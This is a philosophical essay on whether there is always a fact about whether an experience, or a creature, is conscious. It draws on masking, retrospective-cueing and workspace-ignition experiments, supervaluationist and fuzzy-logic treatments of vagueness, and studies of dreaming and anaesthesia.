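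Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene (2005) found a similar pattern in brain recordings, which Dehaene (2026) presented in a lecture. Words that people saw and words that they missed produced the same responses up to about 180 milliseconds. The responses diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in the waves that peaked at 436 and 576 milliseconds.

The ratings are less consistent than this suggests. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) reviews the conflicting results. A task with masked numbers also produced ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale. But people gave middling ratings to masked shapes, moving dots and faint gratings, and even to masked words in Sergent and Dehaene's own paper. In *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) repeated the work with words and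 did find middling ratings. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) compared different ways of collecting reports and contrasted the all-or-none result with the view that conscious perception varies continuously in clarity.

A middling rating is also ambiguous. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* discusses a scale with the option "brief glimpse". Someone who chooses it might be only partly conscious of the stimulus, or fully conscious of a poor and fragmentary view of it. The paper argues that current methods can't separate these possibilities. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) treats consciousness as both. Since a dim experience is still an experience, the gradual ratings don't by themselves support Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that there may be no fact about whether an experience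 occurred.

### Cues that arrive after the stimulus

A different kind of experiment comes closer to the Orwellian and Stalinesque puzzle. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* (2013), Sergent, Wyart and colleagues showed people faint stripes inside one of two circles. The stripes lasted 50 milliseconds, and one of the circles dimmed at some point between 400 milliseconds before they appeared and 400 milliseconds after (Mind Hacks, *A retrospective editing of consciousness*, 2013). The dimming drew attention to that side. When the circle with the stripes dimmed, even after the stripes had gone, people were better at detecting the stripes and judging their orientation, and rated them as more visible.

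The cue may have made people conscious of stripes they would otherwise have missed, or it may only have helped them hold on to details of something they had already seen. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* (Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed the results of 17. Each participant was shown a striped patch, the target, and then turned a second patch until its orientation matched, guessing if they hadn't seen the target. The cue came 100 milliseconds before the target, or 100 or 400 milliseconds after it.

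Someone who guesses is equally likely to make an error of any size, while someone who saw the stripes will usually make a small one. Thibault and colleagues therefore described the probability of an error $x$ as a mixture:

$$p(x) = \frac{P}{2\pi} + (1-P)\,\frac{e^{\kappa\cos x}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}$$

Here $P$ is the proportion of guesses, $\kappa$ is the precision of the other responses, and $I_0(\kappa)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The cue should raise $\kappa$ if it only protected the details of a memory, and lower $P$ if it turned missed stripes into seen ones.

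Without a cue, people guessed on about 45% of trials. They guessed less often when the cue was on the correct side than when it was on the wrong side. This effect was smaller but still present when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the target. The cues made no significant difference to precision. Thibault and colleagues concluded that attention had brought the stripes into consciousness after the stripes had disappeared.

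That is a Stalinesque interpretation, and the data don't rule out an Orwellian one. The experiment is evidence against the memory gradually losing detail, but people might have briefly seen the stripes and then lost the whole memory unless a cue preserved it. Such a cue would also reduce guessing without changing precision. Thibault and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that someone who can't report a single target less than a second later didn't consciously perceive it. The assumption may be reasonable, but it presupposes an answer to a question that Dennett and Kinsbourne say has none.

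Later studies have found the effect in more cases, but they still depend on the assumption. In *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that people relied more on late cues as the target became harder to see, even when no prompt to respond followed the cue. *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* reports that a late cue can help people recover a word they missed in a stream of speech. preLights' *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) discusses a February 2026 preprint that makes a similar claim about written words whose sensory trace has gone.

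Reaction times don't straightforwardly date the experience either. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* reports an experiment that used sounds as late cues. The researchers expected slower responses, because consciousness of the target would begin later, but people responded faster when the sound came from the same side as the target.

### A split in brain activity without a report

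In most of these experiments, people knew that they would have to report what they perceived, so an all-or-none result might come from their decision about what to report. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tried to rule this out. They played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, at several volumes around the limit of hearing, and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. In one session, the participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the other, they did things unrelated to the vowels, such as mental arithmetic.

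The average response can rise steeply with volume even if all vowels at a given volume produce much the same activity, so it alone can't show whether perception is all-or-none. Sergent and colleagues looked instead at how much the response varied from trial to trial. If the same vowel sometimes produces high activity and sometimes leaves the brain near its baseline, the responses should vary most at the limit of hearing, where the two outcomes are mixed.

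They found this pattern from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the vowel began. Before then, a model without a split fitted the data better. In the session with ratings, high activity usually went with hearing the vowel. The researchers didn't use any of the person's answers to fit the model. Even so, given one trial on which a person heard a faint vowel and one on which they didn't, their method would have identified which was which more than three times in four.

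The split also appeared when people had no task involving the vowels. The researchers asked them at random times what was on their minds, and 19% of the answers were "the sound". The earlier brain activity predicted when people would give this answer. Seven more participants who did only the passive session showed the same late activity, and five others showed the split with pure tones instead of vowels.

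This is good evidence that the split doesn't depend on having to report the sound. It is weaker evidence about what people experienced, because the question about what was on their minds came two to three seconds after the vowel. Someone could have heard it and forgotten it by then, or heard it while thinking mainly about something else. The recordings also couldn't locate activity precisely, so the late activity may have come from the temporal lobes alone, not from a wide network.

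The study also ruled out the P300, a large electrical wave that workspace theorists had proposed as the mark of consciousness. When people had no task involving the sounds, the P300 disappeared but the split remained. Sergent and colleagues now associate the P300 with decisions and suggest that consciousness without a task requires only part of the workspace.

### Ignition when an image disappears

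The Cogitate consortium ran the largest recent test of workspace theory, and supporters of rival theories agreed on predictions before the experiments began. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy.

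Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, because each change should update the workspace. The rival integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how much a network affects itself as a unified whole. Its supporters predicted that activity and synchronisation at the back of the cortex would last as long as the image.

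At least one prediction of each theory failed. Some electrodes at the back of the brain responded for as long as the image lasted, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted responses to both its appearance and its disappearance. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

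The experiment bears on whether ignition could be property K, but it doesn't test whether consciousness begins suddenly at the limit of perception, because the images were clearly visible. People's experience changes when an image gives way to a blank screen. If prefrontal ignition marks the start of each new experience, it should have occurred then too. Its absence suggests that workspace theorists must put the relevant event somewhere else or say that not every new experience begins with one. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), supporters of the theory have published their own reading of the results. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

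### What a sudden onset would establish

"Sudden" can mean here either that the activity is all-or-none in strength, so that few trials fall between high and low, or that it begins at a precise moment. The 2021 study supports the first meaning much more strongly. It dates the beginning of the split only to between 250 and 300 milliseconds, and the split lasts for more than 400 milliseconds.

If the strength of the response is all-or-none, it is harder to defend the claim that there may be no fact about whether someone had a particular experience. If the disc's representation nearly always either ignites or dies away, few cases will fall in between. Dennett and Kinsbourne would then be wrong to say that no discontinuity divides the cases, at least for stimuli like these.

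Identifying consciousness with ignition would do less to settle questions of timing. In colour phi, the green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one. If ignition for the red spot came about 270 milliseconds after it appeared, as for the words in the attentional blink, and the earliest cortical response to the green spot came about 100 milliseconds after that spot appeared, the two would be roughly 30 milliseconds apart. These figures come from different stimuli, so they are only a rough guide. But even someone who accepted the identification would need a more exact onset than experiments have so far found.

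Identifying ignition with the start of experience is a further step. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* (2017) describes a graded brain signal that comes before the all-or-none waves and best predicts how clear an experience is. A theorist who takes this signal as the start of experience will date the experience earlier than one who chooses ignition, and both can cite people's reports in support. Sergent and colleagues call the activity before the split "preconscious", but a defender of the Orwellian account would say that people were briefly conscious of some sounds at that stage and then forgot them.

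Workspace theorists can reasonably answer that ignition makes a content available for many uses, which explains why conscious contents can guide speech, memory and action. If further experiments confirm that these powers arrive together, the demand for an independent reason will lose much of its force against them. Someone who agrees with Block that consciousness is something over and above these effects could still object that ignition might be the wrong event, but Dennett and Kinsbourne can't, because they think there is nothing over and above the effects. Their case for indeterminate occurrence therefore depends on the powers arriving separately, while their case for indeterminate timing needs only that ignition, like any process in the brain, takes time to build up.

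## If single experiences are indeterminate, is it indeterminate whether anyone is conscious?

Suppose that Dennett and Kinsbourne are right about the disc, whatever experiments on ignition eventually show, and there is no fact about whether the viewer experienced it. It is largely a question of logic whether there could then be no fact about whether *she* is conscious. Write $C(e)$ for "event $e$ is conscious". On the usual definition, a system, whether an animal or a machine, is conscious when

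$$\exists e\, C(e)$$

which means that at least one event $e$ in the system is conscious.

The local claim about occurrence is that $C(e)$ is indeterminate for some events, and the global claim is that $\exists e\, C(e)$ is indeterminate for some systems. Whether the local claim implies the global one depends on how indeterminacy in the instances of a "some" statement affects the statement itself, and theories of vagueness differ on this.

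### Truth on every sharpening

According to supervaluationism, a statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening (every permissible way of drawing exact lines for its vague words). It is determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine called this a "principle of non-pedantry", because a statement counts as true if its truth doesn't depend on which exact meaning the speaker has in mind.

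Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate. But the blob falls on one side or the other of every permissible line, so "the blob is pink or red" is determinately true and "the blob is pink and red" is determinately false. Fine calls such ties between borderline statements *penumbral connections*. They limit which sharpenings are permissible. If a sharpening counts Herbert as bald, it must also count a man with fewer hairs as bald. A sharpening must also give a word the same meaning throughout a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that even "either this is an autograph or it isn't" could be false if "autograph" changed meaning halfway through.

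Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that an event becomes conscious by temporarily dominating the cortex. Suppose that the permissible thresholds for consciousness are 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds of dominance. These figures and the durations in the three cases below are invented. A realistic range would contain many more thresholds, and its limits would probably be vague.

### Case one: a brief event and a long one

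One event dominates a person's cortex for 80 milliseconds and another for 400. The 80-millisecond event is conscious if the threshold is 50 milliseconds, but not if it is 100 or 150, so it is indeterminate whether she experienced it. The 400-millisecond event exceeds all three thresholds. She therefore has at least one conscious event on every sharpening, so she is determinately conscious.

She could have ten thousand of the brief events for every long one, and this would still be true. The viewer in the metacontrast experiment is in a similar position. There may be no fact about whether she saw the disc, but she clearly saw the ring, just as the British Empire was clearly informed of many things besides its truce.

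*Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Michael Tye's book, extends the point about arbitrary thresholds to most physical processes that might explain consciousness. It concludes that some mental states are indeterminate. One can accept this and still hold that every creature is either determinately conscious or determinately not, provided that any creature with borderline conscious states also has a clearly conscious one.

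The 400-millisecond event also shows that an event can be determinately conscious even if there is no fact about exactly when it becomes conscious. If an event becomes conscious on reaching the threshold, this one does so 50, 100 or 150 milliseconds after it begins to dominate, depending on the sharpening. It reaches the threshold on all three sharpenings, so it is determinately conscious.

### Case two: three versions of one experience

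Now suppose that a content dominates the cortex for 180 milliseconds while the brain revises it, producing three successive versions that last 60 milliseconds each. This might happen when a viewer's brain turns two coloured spots into a single moving one. Suppose also that the person experiences only the version in place when the dominance reaches the threshold. She experiences the first version if the threshold is 50 milliseconds, the second if it is 100 and the third if it is 150. Suppose, finally, that nothing else in her brain is a candidate for being conscious.

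Each version is conscious on one sharpening (one way of making "conscious" precise) and not on the other two, so it is indeterminate whether that version is conscious. But on every sharpening, one of the versions is conscious, so it is determinately true that some event is conscious. The person is therefore determinately conscious, even though none of her events is determinately conscious.

Clouds raise the same issue. A cloud has no exact edge, so many slightly different collections of water droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) describes the supervaluationist solution, which Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin defend. On this view, exactly one of the collections is a cloud under each permissible way of making "cloud" precise, but which one it is varies. So it is determinately true that there is one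 cloud in the sky, even though there is no fact about which collection it is.

A minimum duration alone couldn't produce case two. An event that passes the strictest threshold also passes the more lenient ones, so if each sharpening made at least one event conscious, the longest event would be conscious on all of them. The verdict in case two depends on the added rule that exactly one version counts. Dennett and Kinsbourne might object to this rule, since they deny that any version is the true record of her experience. The weaker rule that at least one version counts would be enough to make her determinately conscious.

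Either rule needs a justification. Critics of the solution for clouds object that it assumes there is one cloud. A supervaluationist can reply that this is an obvious fact, which a theory should explain but needn't prove. The same reply is reasonable when a person has just told us about a moving spot. It doesn't work for a creature whose consciousness is in doubt, because insisting that one of its events must be conscious would assume the answer. Case two is a way for a creature to be determinately conscious, but we can't use it to argue that a creature is conscious when that is in doubt.

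### Case three: only brief events

The last system has only 80-millisecond events. If the threshold is 50 milliseconds, all of them are conscious and so is the system. If it is 100 or 150, neither the events nor the system is conscious. So it is indeterminate whether the system is conscious at all. The disc doesn't show that any real creature or machine is like this.

| Statement | Threshold 50 ms | Threshold 100 ms | Threshold 150 ms | Status |
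|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: the 80 ms event is conscious | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Case one: the 400 ms event is conscious | true | true | true | determinately true |
| **Case one: some event is conscious** | true | true | true | **determinately true** |
| Case two: the first version is conscious | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Case two: the second version is conscious | false | true | false | indeterminate |
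| Case two: the third version is conscious | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| **Case two: some event is conscious** | true | true | true | **determinately true** |
| Case three: any given 80 ms event is conscious | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| **Case three: some event is conscious** | true | false | false | **indeterminate** |

If it is indeterminate whether one 80-millisecond event is conscious, it is also indeterminate whether a system with a thousand such events has any conscious ones. Every sharpening applies the same threshold to all the events, and they all last equally long, so either all of them are conscious or none are. The number of events would matter if each had its own one-in-three chance of being conscious, independent of the others. Even an epistemicist, who thinks that one threshold is correct and that we can't know which, would be no more confident that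 at least one of the thousand is conscious than that a single event is.

Doubts due to vagueness may combine differently from ordinary uncertainty. John MacFarlane discusses a proposal of this kind by Stephen Schiffer in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*. If you toss two fair coins, you should give a probability of one quarter to both landing heads. But suppose one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old, and you half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that both are true. MacFarlane finds the idea plausible, but he shows that Schiffer's rules for combining the two kinds of doubt can contradict each other.

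### From a doubtful system to a doubtful event

In case three, both the system and its events are indeterminate. This is no accident. If it is indeterminate whether a system is conscious, then none of its events is determinately conscious and at least one is indeterminate. *Quantifier Variance and Vagueness* writes $\triangle$ for "it is definite that" and $\triangledown$ for "it is indefinite whether". In that notation, the result is:

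$$\triangledown\,\exists e\, C(e)\;\rightarrow\;\neg\exists e\,\triangle C(e)\;\wedge\;\exists e\,\triangledown C(e)$$

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that it is indeterminate whether the system is conscious. Then "some event is conscious" is true on at least one sharpening, call it $S$, and false on at least one other, call it $T$.
2. On $T$, none of the system's events is conscious. So no event is conscious on every sharpening, which means that none is determinately conscious.
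3. On $S$, at least one event is conscious. Call it $a$. Since no event is conscious on $T$, $a$ isn't conscious on $T$.
4. So $a$ is conscious on one sharpening and not on another, and it is indeterminate whether $a$ is conscious.

The sharpenings don't have to be durations. They could be thresholds of intensity, or quite different candidate meanings of "conscious".

Global indeterminacy therefore implies local indeterminacy about occurrence, but cases one and two show that the converse doesn't hold. Someone who thinks that every event is either determinately conscious or determinately not must say the same about every creature. *Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague* (2008) gives four necessary conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything and argues that "conscious state" can't meet all of them, so the concept must be sharp. It then extends this conclusion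 to "conscious creature". If the argument about states works, the proof above supports the extension.

The result also limits what Block can say. If there is no fact about whether his borderline fish is conscious, some event in the fish must be indeterminate too. He can still hold that every event in a human brain is either conscious or not, but he cannot say the same of every brain.

It is consistent to hold that there may be no fact about the disc but that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. No one clearly holds this position, and anyone who did would have to deny that systems like the one in case three exist.

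### Fuzzy logic and the highest value

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). In the standard version, "A or B" has the higher of the two values and "A and B" the lower. "Not A" has 1 minus the value of A. A "some" statement is like a long series of "or"s, so it takes the highest value of its instances. If $v$ is the degree of truth,

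$$v\big(\exists e\, C(e)\big)=\max_e\, v\big(C(e)\big)$$

For illustration, we can define the degree to which an event is conscious as the fraction of the three thresholds on which it counts as conscious. This definition makes the comparison easy, though fuzzy logic doesn't require it.

In case one, the values are 1/3 and 1. The highest is 1, so it is completely true that the person is conscious, as it was under supervaluationism. In case three, every event has the value 1/3, so "some event is conscious" does too, and the result again matches supervaluationism. But in case two, the three versions also have 1/3 each, so the highest value is 1/3 and it is no longer completely true that the person is conscious. A logic with only three values (true, false and indeterminate) gives the same results if it also assigns "some event is conscious" the highest value that any event has.

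So a creature can be determinately conscious without any determinately conscious event only under a logic in which a "some" statement can be true when none of its instances is true. Vagueness alone doesn't make this possible.

In fuzzy logic as well, an indeterminate system must have at least one indeterminate event. If the highest value among its events is between 0 and 1, then no event has the value 1 and at least one has a value above 0. Conversely, if a system has a finite number of events, none of them determinately conscious and at least one indeterminate, then in fuzzy logic the system is indeterminate. This second implication fails under supervaluationism, where the three versions in case two are a counterexample.

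### Which logic is right about case two?

Fine's main objection to fuzzy and three-valued logics is that they ignore penumbral connections. "The blob is pink or pink" means that the blob is pink, so the sentence is indeterminate. "The blob is pink or red" is true. Yet "pink" and "red" apply to the blob to the same degree, so a rule that uses only their degrees can't produce both results. Fine gives a similar example of several pretenders to a throne, each of whom is a borderline case of "rightful monarch". "All the pretenders are the rightful monarch" is false, because there can be only one, but no particular pretender makes it false.

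The same objection applies to consciousness. The three versions in case two each have a value of 1/3, and so do the events in a case-three system with exactly three events. Any rule that uses only the values must therefore treat the two systems alike, even though only case two guarantees that one of the events is conscious. Adding the values, up to a maximum of 1, would give the right result for the three versions. But it would also count a system with three 80-millisecond events as determinately conscious, even though thresholds of 100 and 150 milliseconds exclude all three events.

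Fuzzy logic also handles ordinary comparisons poorly. MacFarlane adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe, in which Tek is taller than Tim but both are borderline tall. Suppose "Tek is tall" has the value 0.5 and "Tim is tall" has 0.4. Then "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" has the value 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall". By the same rules, it could be partly true that an 80-millisecond event is conscious while a 90-millisecond one isn't, although no threshold could make the shorter event conscious and the longer one not.

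None of this rules out degrees of truth altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes Dorothy Edgington's theory, which has degrees of truth but keeps classical logic. It also describes a later proposal that her degrees behave like probabilities. On that proposal, the values of the three versions in case two would add up to 1, because only one of them can be conscious. The 80-millisecond events in case three would together still have a value of 1/3, because they pass or fail as a group.

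Supervaluationism has problems too. Every sharpening draws an exact line, so on this theory it is determinately true that, for some number $n$, $n$ milliseconds of dominance is enough for consciousness and $n-1$ isn't. Most people who think "conscious" is vague want to deny this. Supervaluationists reply that no particular number is determinately the cut-off, so there is no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about the "ontological honesty" of saying that there is such a number and then adding that there isn't really a threshold. MacFarlane considers it an advantage of degree theories that they don't force us to accept the corresponding claim about how many dollars it takes to be rich.

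David Lewis defended true "some" statements without true instances by comparing them to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that one owes. This is harder to accept for experiences than for debts. I can settle the debt by choosing any of several horses, but in case two nobody is going to choose a version, and the experience is supposed to have happened already. Tye objected more generally that a statement isn't true as it stands just because it *would* be true however we made its words precise. In case two, his objection would mean that although we could decide to call the person conscious in any of three ways, this doesn't make her conscious already.

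A confusion between "definitely, she experienced one of the versions" and "she definitely experienced a particular one" may not explain why case two seems odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty that J. Robert G. Williams raises for this kind of explanation. A mountain, like a cloud, has many equally good candidates for its exact extent, and none of them is definitely the mountain. If people regularly made the confusion, they should hesitate to say that there is definitely a mountain in front of them, and they don't.

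The choice between the two logics matters little here, because both give the same answer in case one, the ordinary human situation, and in case three, the one that would make the global claim true.

### Assumptions a critic could reject

A critic could deny that any sharpenings are permissible. A threshold of 100 milliseconds makes a 101-millisecond event an experience but not a 99-millisecond one, apparently for no reason. Neil McKinnon and Thomas Sattig make a similar objection about mountains. Something is a mountain because of facts about it, but each sharpening picks out one pile of rock arbitrarily. Lewis answered that there can be good reasons to count some sharpenings as permissible even if there are none for preferring one of them. Someone who thinks, with Block, that consciousness is more than what a brain event does may find this answer unconvincing. But this critic rejects the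 premise that there is no fact about the 80-millisecond event, not the reasoning that follows from it.

Case one assumes that some events are determinately conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept this, but strong illusionists do not, because they think that nothing is phenomenally conscious.

The proof of the converse assumes that the same events exist on every sharpening. Suppose the threshold is definitely 100 milliseconds, and a system has two 80-millisecond bursts of dominance with a tiny gap between them. If it is vague whether the bursts form one long event or two short ones, it is indeterminate whether the system is conscious. But neither burst is conscious on any sharpening, and the long event is conscious on every sharpening on which it exists, so the indeterminacy is about which events exist. Fine suggests avoiding such problems by using a wider but exact range of things and putting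 the vagueness into the predicate. If we count every stretch of activity as an event, with or without gaps, it is indeterminate whether the combined stretch is conscious, and the proof works again.

It must also be definite which events belong to the system. If a clearly conscious event took place on the border between two loosely connected systems, there might be no fact about whether a given one of them was conscious.

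Fine has since given up the idea that a single case can be borderline in itself. On his 2020 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, anyone going through a series from clear cases of a word to clear non-cases must suspend judgement somewhere, but not about any particular case. If this is right, we can't single out event $a$ as indeterminate, as the last step of the proof does. But we can't single out one creature either, so the global claim would need restating before anyone could test it.

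The most important assumption is that a creature is conscious only by having conscious events. *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* argues that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective, like "bent", which applies to a rod with any bend in it. That fits the rule that one conscious event is enough to make a creature conscious, but it doesn't show that a creature needs one to be conscious. A critic might hold that being conscious is a condition of the whole creature, and that an event is an experience only because it happens in a creature in that condition.

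This reverses the order of explanation, but it doesn't by itself defeat the proof, which needs only that a creature is conscious if and only if at least one of its events is. To escape the conclusion, the critic must also say that a creature could be conscious without any conscious events, perhaps in pure wakefulness without thought or sensation. If there is something it is like to be in that state, the state itself seems to be conscious, and the original definition applies to it. If there is nothing it is like, the state isn't phenomenal consciousness.

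## Can a doubt about one moment be a doubt about a whole subject?

Case three described a system with nothing but brief, disputed events. Such a system is hard to find because a human life contains much besides masked discs. For the whole subject to be in doubt, either its life must be short enough to fit inside the disputed period, or the doubt must cover hours of activity.

### A life of a tenth of a second

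Suppose a creature with a brain much like ours comes into existence fully formed, with a disc in front of its eyes. Its brain represents the disc, and the representation takes part in the dominant activity of its cortex for 80 milliseconds. Then the creature dies. Nothing else in its brain came close to being conscious. Was the creature ever conscious?

Someone who accepts the local claim about occurrence has a good reason to say there is no fact in the creature's case either. If nothing settles whether the viewer in the metacontrast experiment saw the disc, it is hard to see what could settle the matter for the creature, which, unlike the viewer, never sees a ring.

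The best reply is that the creature is definitely *not* conscious. If an event is conscious because of its effects, as Dennett and Kinsbourne think, the creature dies before the disc can have many of them. Dennett made a similar point in "Are Dreams Experiences?" (1976, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981). He called a subject who experiences each moment without remembering the last a "hopelessly impoverished model of experience", and found it plausible that things which come and go without leaving any trace in memory are "simply not experienced".

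This reply may force its defender to accept the Stalinesque account. If an event that leaves no memory trace isn't an experience, and the disc left no trace in the viewer, then she never experienced it. The defender could answer that the disc did leave some traces in the viewer, so it had some of the usual effects. But then we can imagine the creature living slightly longer, until its disc has had about as many effects as hers. If there is no fact about whether the viewer experienced her disc, then there is also no fact about whether the creature was ever conscious.

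One could also object, correctly, that nothing gets revised in the creature's brain, so neither the Orwellian nor the Stalinesque account applies to it. The doubt about the creature comes from the lack of a threshold for property K, not from the puzzle about revision, and it would arise even if nobody had discovered colour phi or metacontrast.

So a person who thinks that some events fall short of any clear threshold should accept the global claim for at least one possible creature. She can still insist that there is always a fact about whether an *actual* creature is conscious. An ant, for example, lives for weeks or longer, so the events in its brain have plenty of time to affect one another and its behavior. Real animals come closest to the imagined creature when they first become conscious. If an animal's first experience has no exact onset, then for a fraction of a second there is no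 fact about whether it has been conscious yet. An animal that died in that fraction of a second would be a real case, though nobody could identify it.

### Dreams that nobody experienced

Dennett's 1976 paper raises a doubt about much longer periods. Most people assume dreams are experiences we have during sleep and sometimes remember when we wake. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had denied this on conceptual grounds. Dennett thought Malcolm's arguments too drastic but proposed a scientific hypothesis that, if correct, would make Malcolm's conclusion true.

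He began with dreams that seem to anticipate what wakes the dreamer. In one of his own, he searched a long time for a neighbour's goat, and when he found her, her bleat merged with the buzz of an alarm clock he hadn't used for months. In an experiment, researchers woke a man by dripping cold water on his back. The man reported a dream in which debris had hit an opera singer, and he felt water dripping on him as he bent over her. If the man experienced the story in order while asleep, it is odd that it led up to something that hadn't happened yet.

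Coincidence may explain such cases, and Dennett admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Alternatively, the brain may keep a stock of ready-made dreams and insert a suitable one into memory on waking, like a cassette into a player. Dennett then extended the idea to all dreams. In the most plausible version, the brain composes a dream unconsciously during sleep and stores it directly in memory, so you wake up with the false impression of having lived through it.

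This version matches the ordinary view on when the brain composes the dream and what the sleeper remembers, and differs only on whether anyone experienced the dream in between. The disagreement looks just like the one between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts, except that it covers many minutes of sleep instead of a fraction of a second.

Dennett did not conclude that there is no fact of the matter. He rejected the argument that if no dreamer's memory could decide between the two theories, they don't really differ. If some kind of brain activity always accompanied waking experience, and we had a theory explaining why, its absence during dreams would be evidence that dreams aren't experiences.

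Dennett illustrates what to look for with a woman called Jones. Something happens in her brain at noon that makes her vividly "remember", at 12:15, having seen a ghost at noon. If she had looked horrified at noon, we would say that she hallucinated then. But she carried on as usual, so Dennett was inclined to say that she hallucinated a *memory* at 12:15, because the event at noon hadn't contributed to the state controlling her behaviour. By the same standard, a nightmare with cries and sweaty palms is an experience. A dream during which the sleeper lies still may not be, unless much of the system that controls waking behaviour is active despite her stillness. Dennett called it an "open, and theoretical question" whether dreams pass this test.

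Even if they all fail, the person who wakes up is still conscious. Dennett rejected the inference from seeming to remember an experience to having had it, but he accepted that if something seems a certain way to you *now*, then it is like something for you now. So even a false memory of a dream is an experience. Doubt about dreams would be doubt about a whole subject only for a creature that spent its whole life dreaming.

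One passage in the paper has wider consequences. Dennett proposed that experiencing something might just be recording it in memory, at least when it gets there in the normal way. He noted that whether animals experience anything would then depend on what we mean by "recall". But he offered this as a useful change to our ordinary concepts, and said that denying it wouldn't be a contradiction. If the proposal leaves no fact about whether animals experience anything, that is because nobody has settled what "recall" covers, not because of the short intervals in the 1992 argument.

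### Answers from inside a dream

Researchers have since found ways to get responses from people while they are dreaming. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming. Most lucid dreams occur during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when sleepers are largely paralysed but can still move their eyes, so she can tell researchers that she is dreaming with a sequence of eye movements agreed in advance. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signalled that they were about to clench first the left hand and then the right in their dream. The researchers compared their brain activity with that of people really moving their hands, and took the result as confirmation of what the dreamers had signalled.

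Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, went further and asked dreamers questions they couldn't have prepared for. Four teams in different countries worked with 36 people, including one with narcolepsy. The participants had practised answering by moving their eyes or facial muscles. One 19-year-old signalled during a nap that he was dreaming. The researchers asked him for 8 minus 6, and within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. When they repeated the question, he gave the same answer.

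The teams asked 158 questions during lucid dreams that the sleeper had signalled. They got 29 correct answers, from six people, and five wrong ones. In most of the other cases the sleeper didn't respond, and in some the experts who checked the recordings couldn't agree on what the response was. For 26 of the 29 correct answers, the experts all agreed that the person was in REM sleep. In another 379 attempts during REM sleep without any sign of lucidity, the researchers got only one correct answer.

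Dennett suggested that, on the cassette theory, the brain might include a scene about knowing that one is dreaming as it composes the story of a lucid dream. That would explain why people *remember* having been lucid, but not why they answer questions while still asleep. The answers also meet the standard he applied to Jones, because what was happening in the dreamer's brain was controlling her behaviour at the time.

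A defender of the cassette theory could say that the brain heard the question, worked out the answer and replied, all unconsciously. Dennett and Kinsbourne's Stalinesque theorist said the same about a quick button press. But a button press can start within a fraction of a second, before the brain has finished processing the stimulus. The dreamer has to understand a sentence, remember instructions from before she fell asleep, do a sum and turn the result into a series of movements. Anyone who calls all of this unconscious needs a reason to think that ordinary conversation isn't unconscious too.

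Waking reports only roughly match these recordings. One participant answered "4 minus 0" correctly but later said the question had been "4 plus 0". Others forgot the exchange. So failing to remember something from a dream is poor evidence that nobody experienced it.

We can learn much less from the study about ordinary dreams. People who don't know they are dreaming may experience a great deal but not know that someone outside the dream wants an answer, or they may not hear the question. Konkoly and colleagues also raise the possibility that some parts of the brain are in REM sleep while others are closer to waking, in which case lucid dreamers may not be representative of other dreamers.

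### Anaesthetic or amnesia?

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), Dennett asked how we know that people under general anaesthetic don't feel everything and then forget it. In the 1940s, some doctors mistakenly used curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, as an anaesthetic. Their patients lay quietly through major surgery and afterwards complained of having been in agony. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until a doctor took curare himself and confirmed their accounts.

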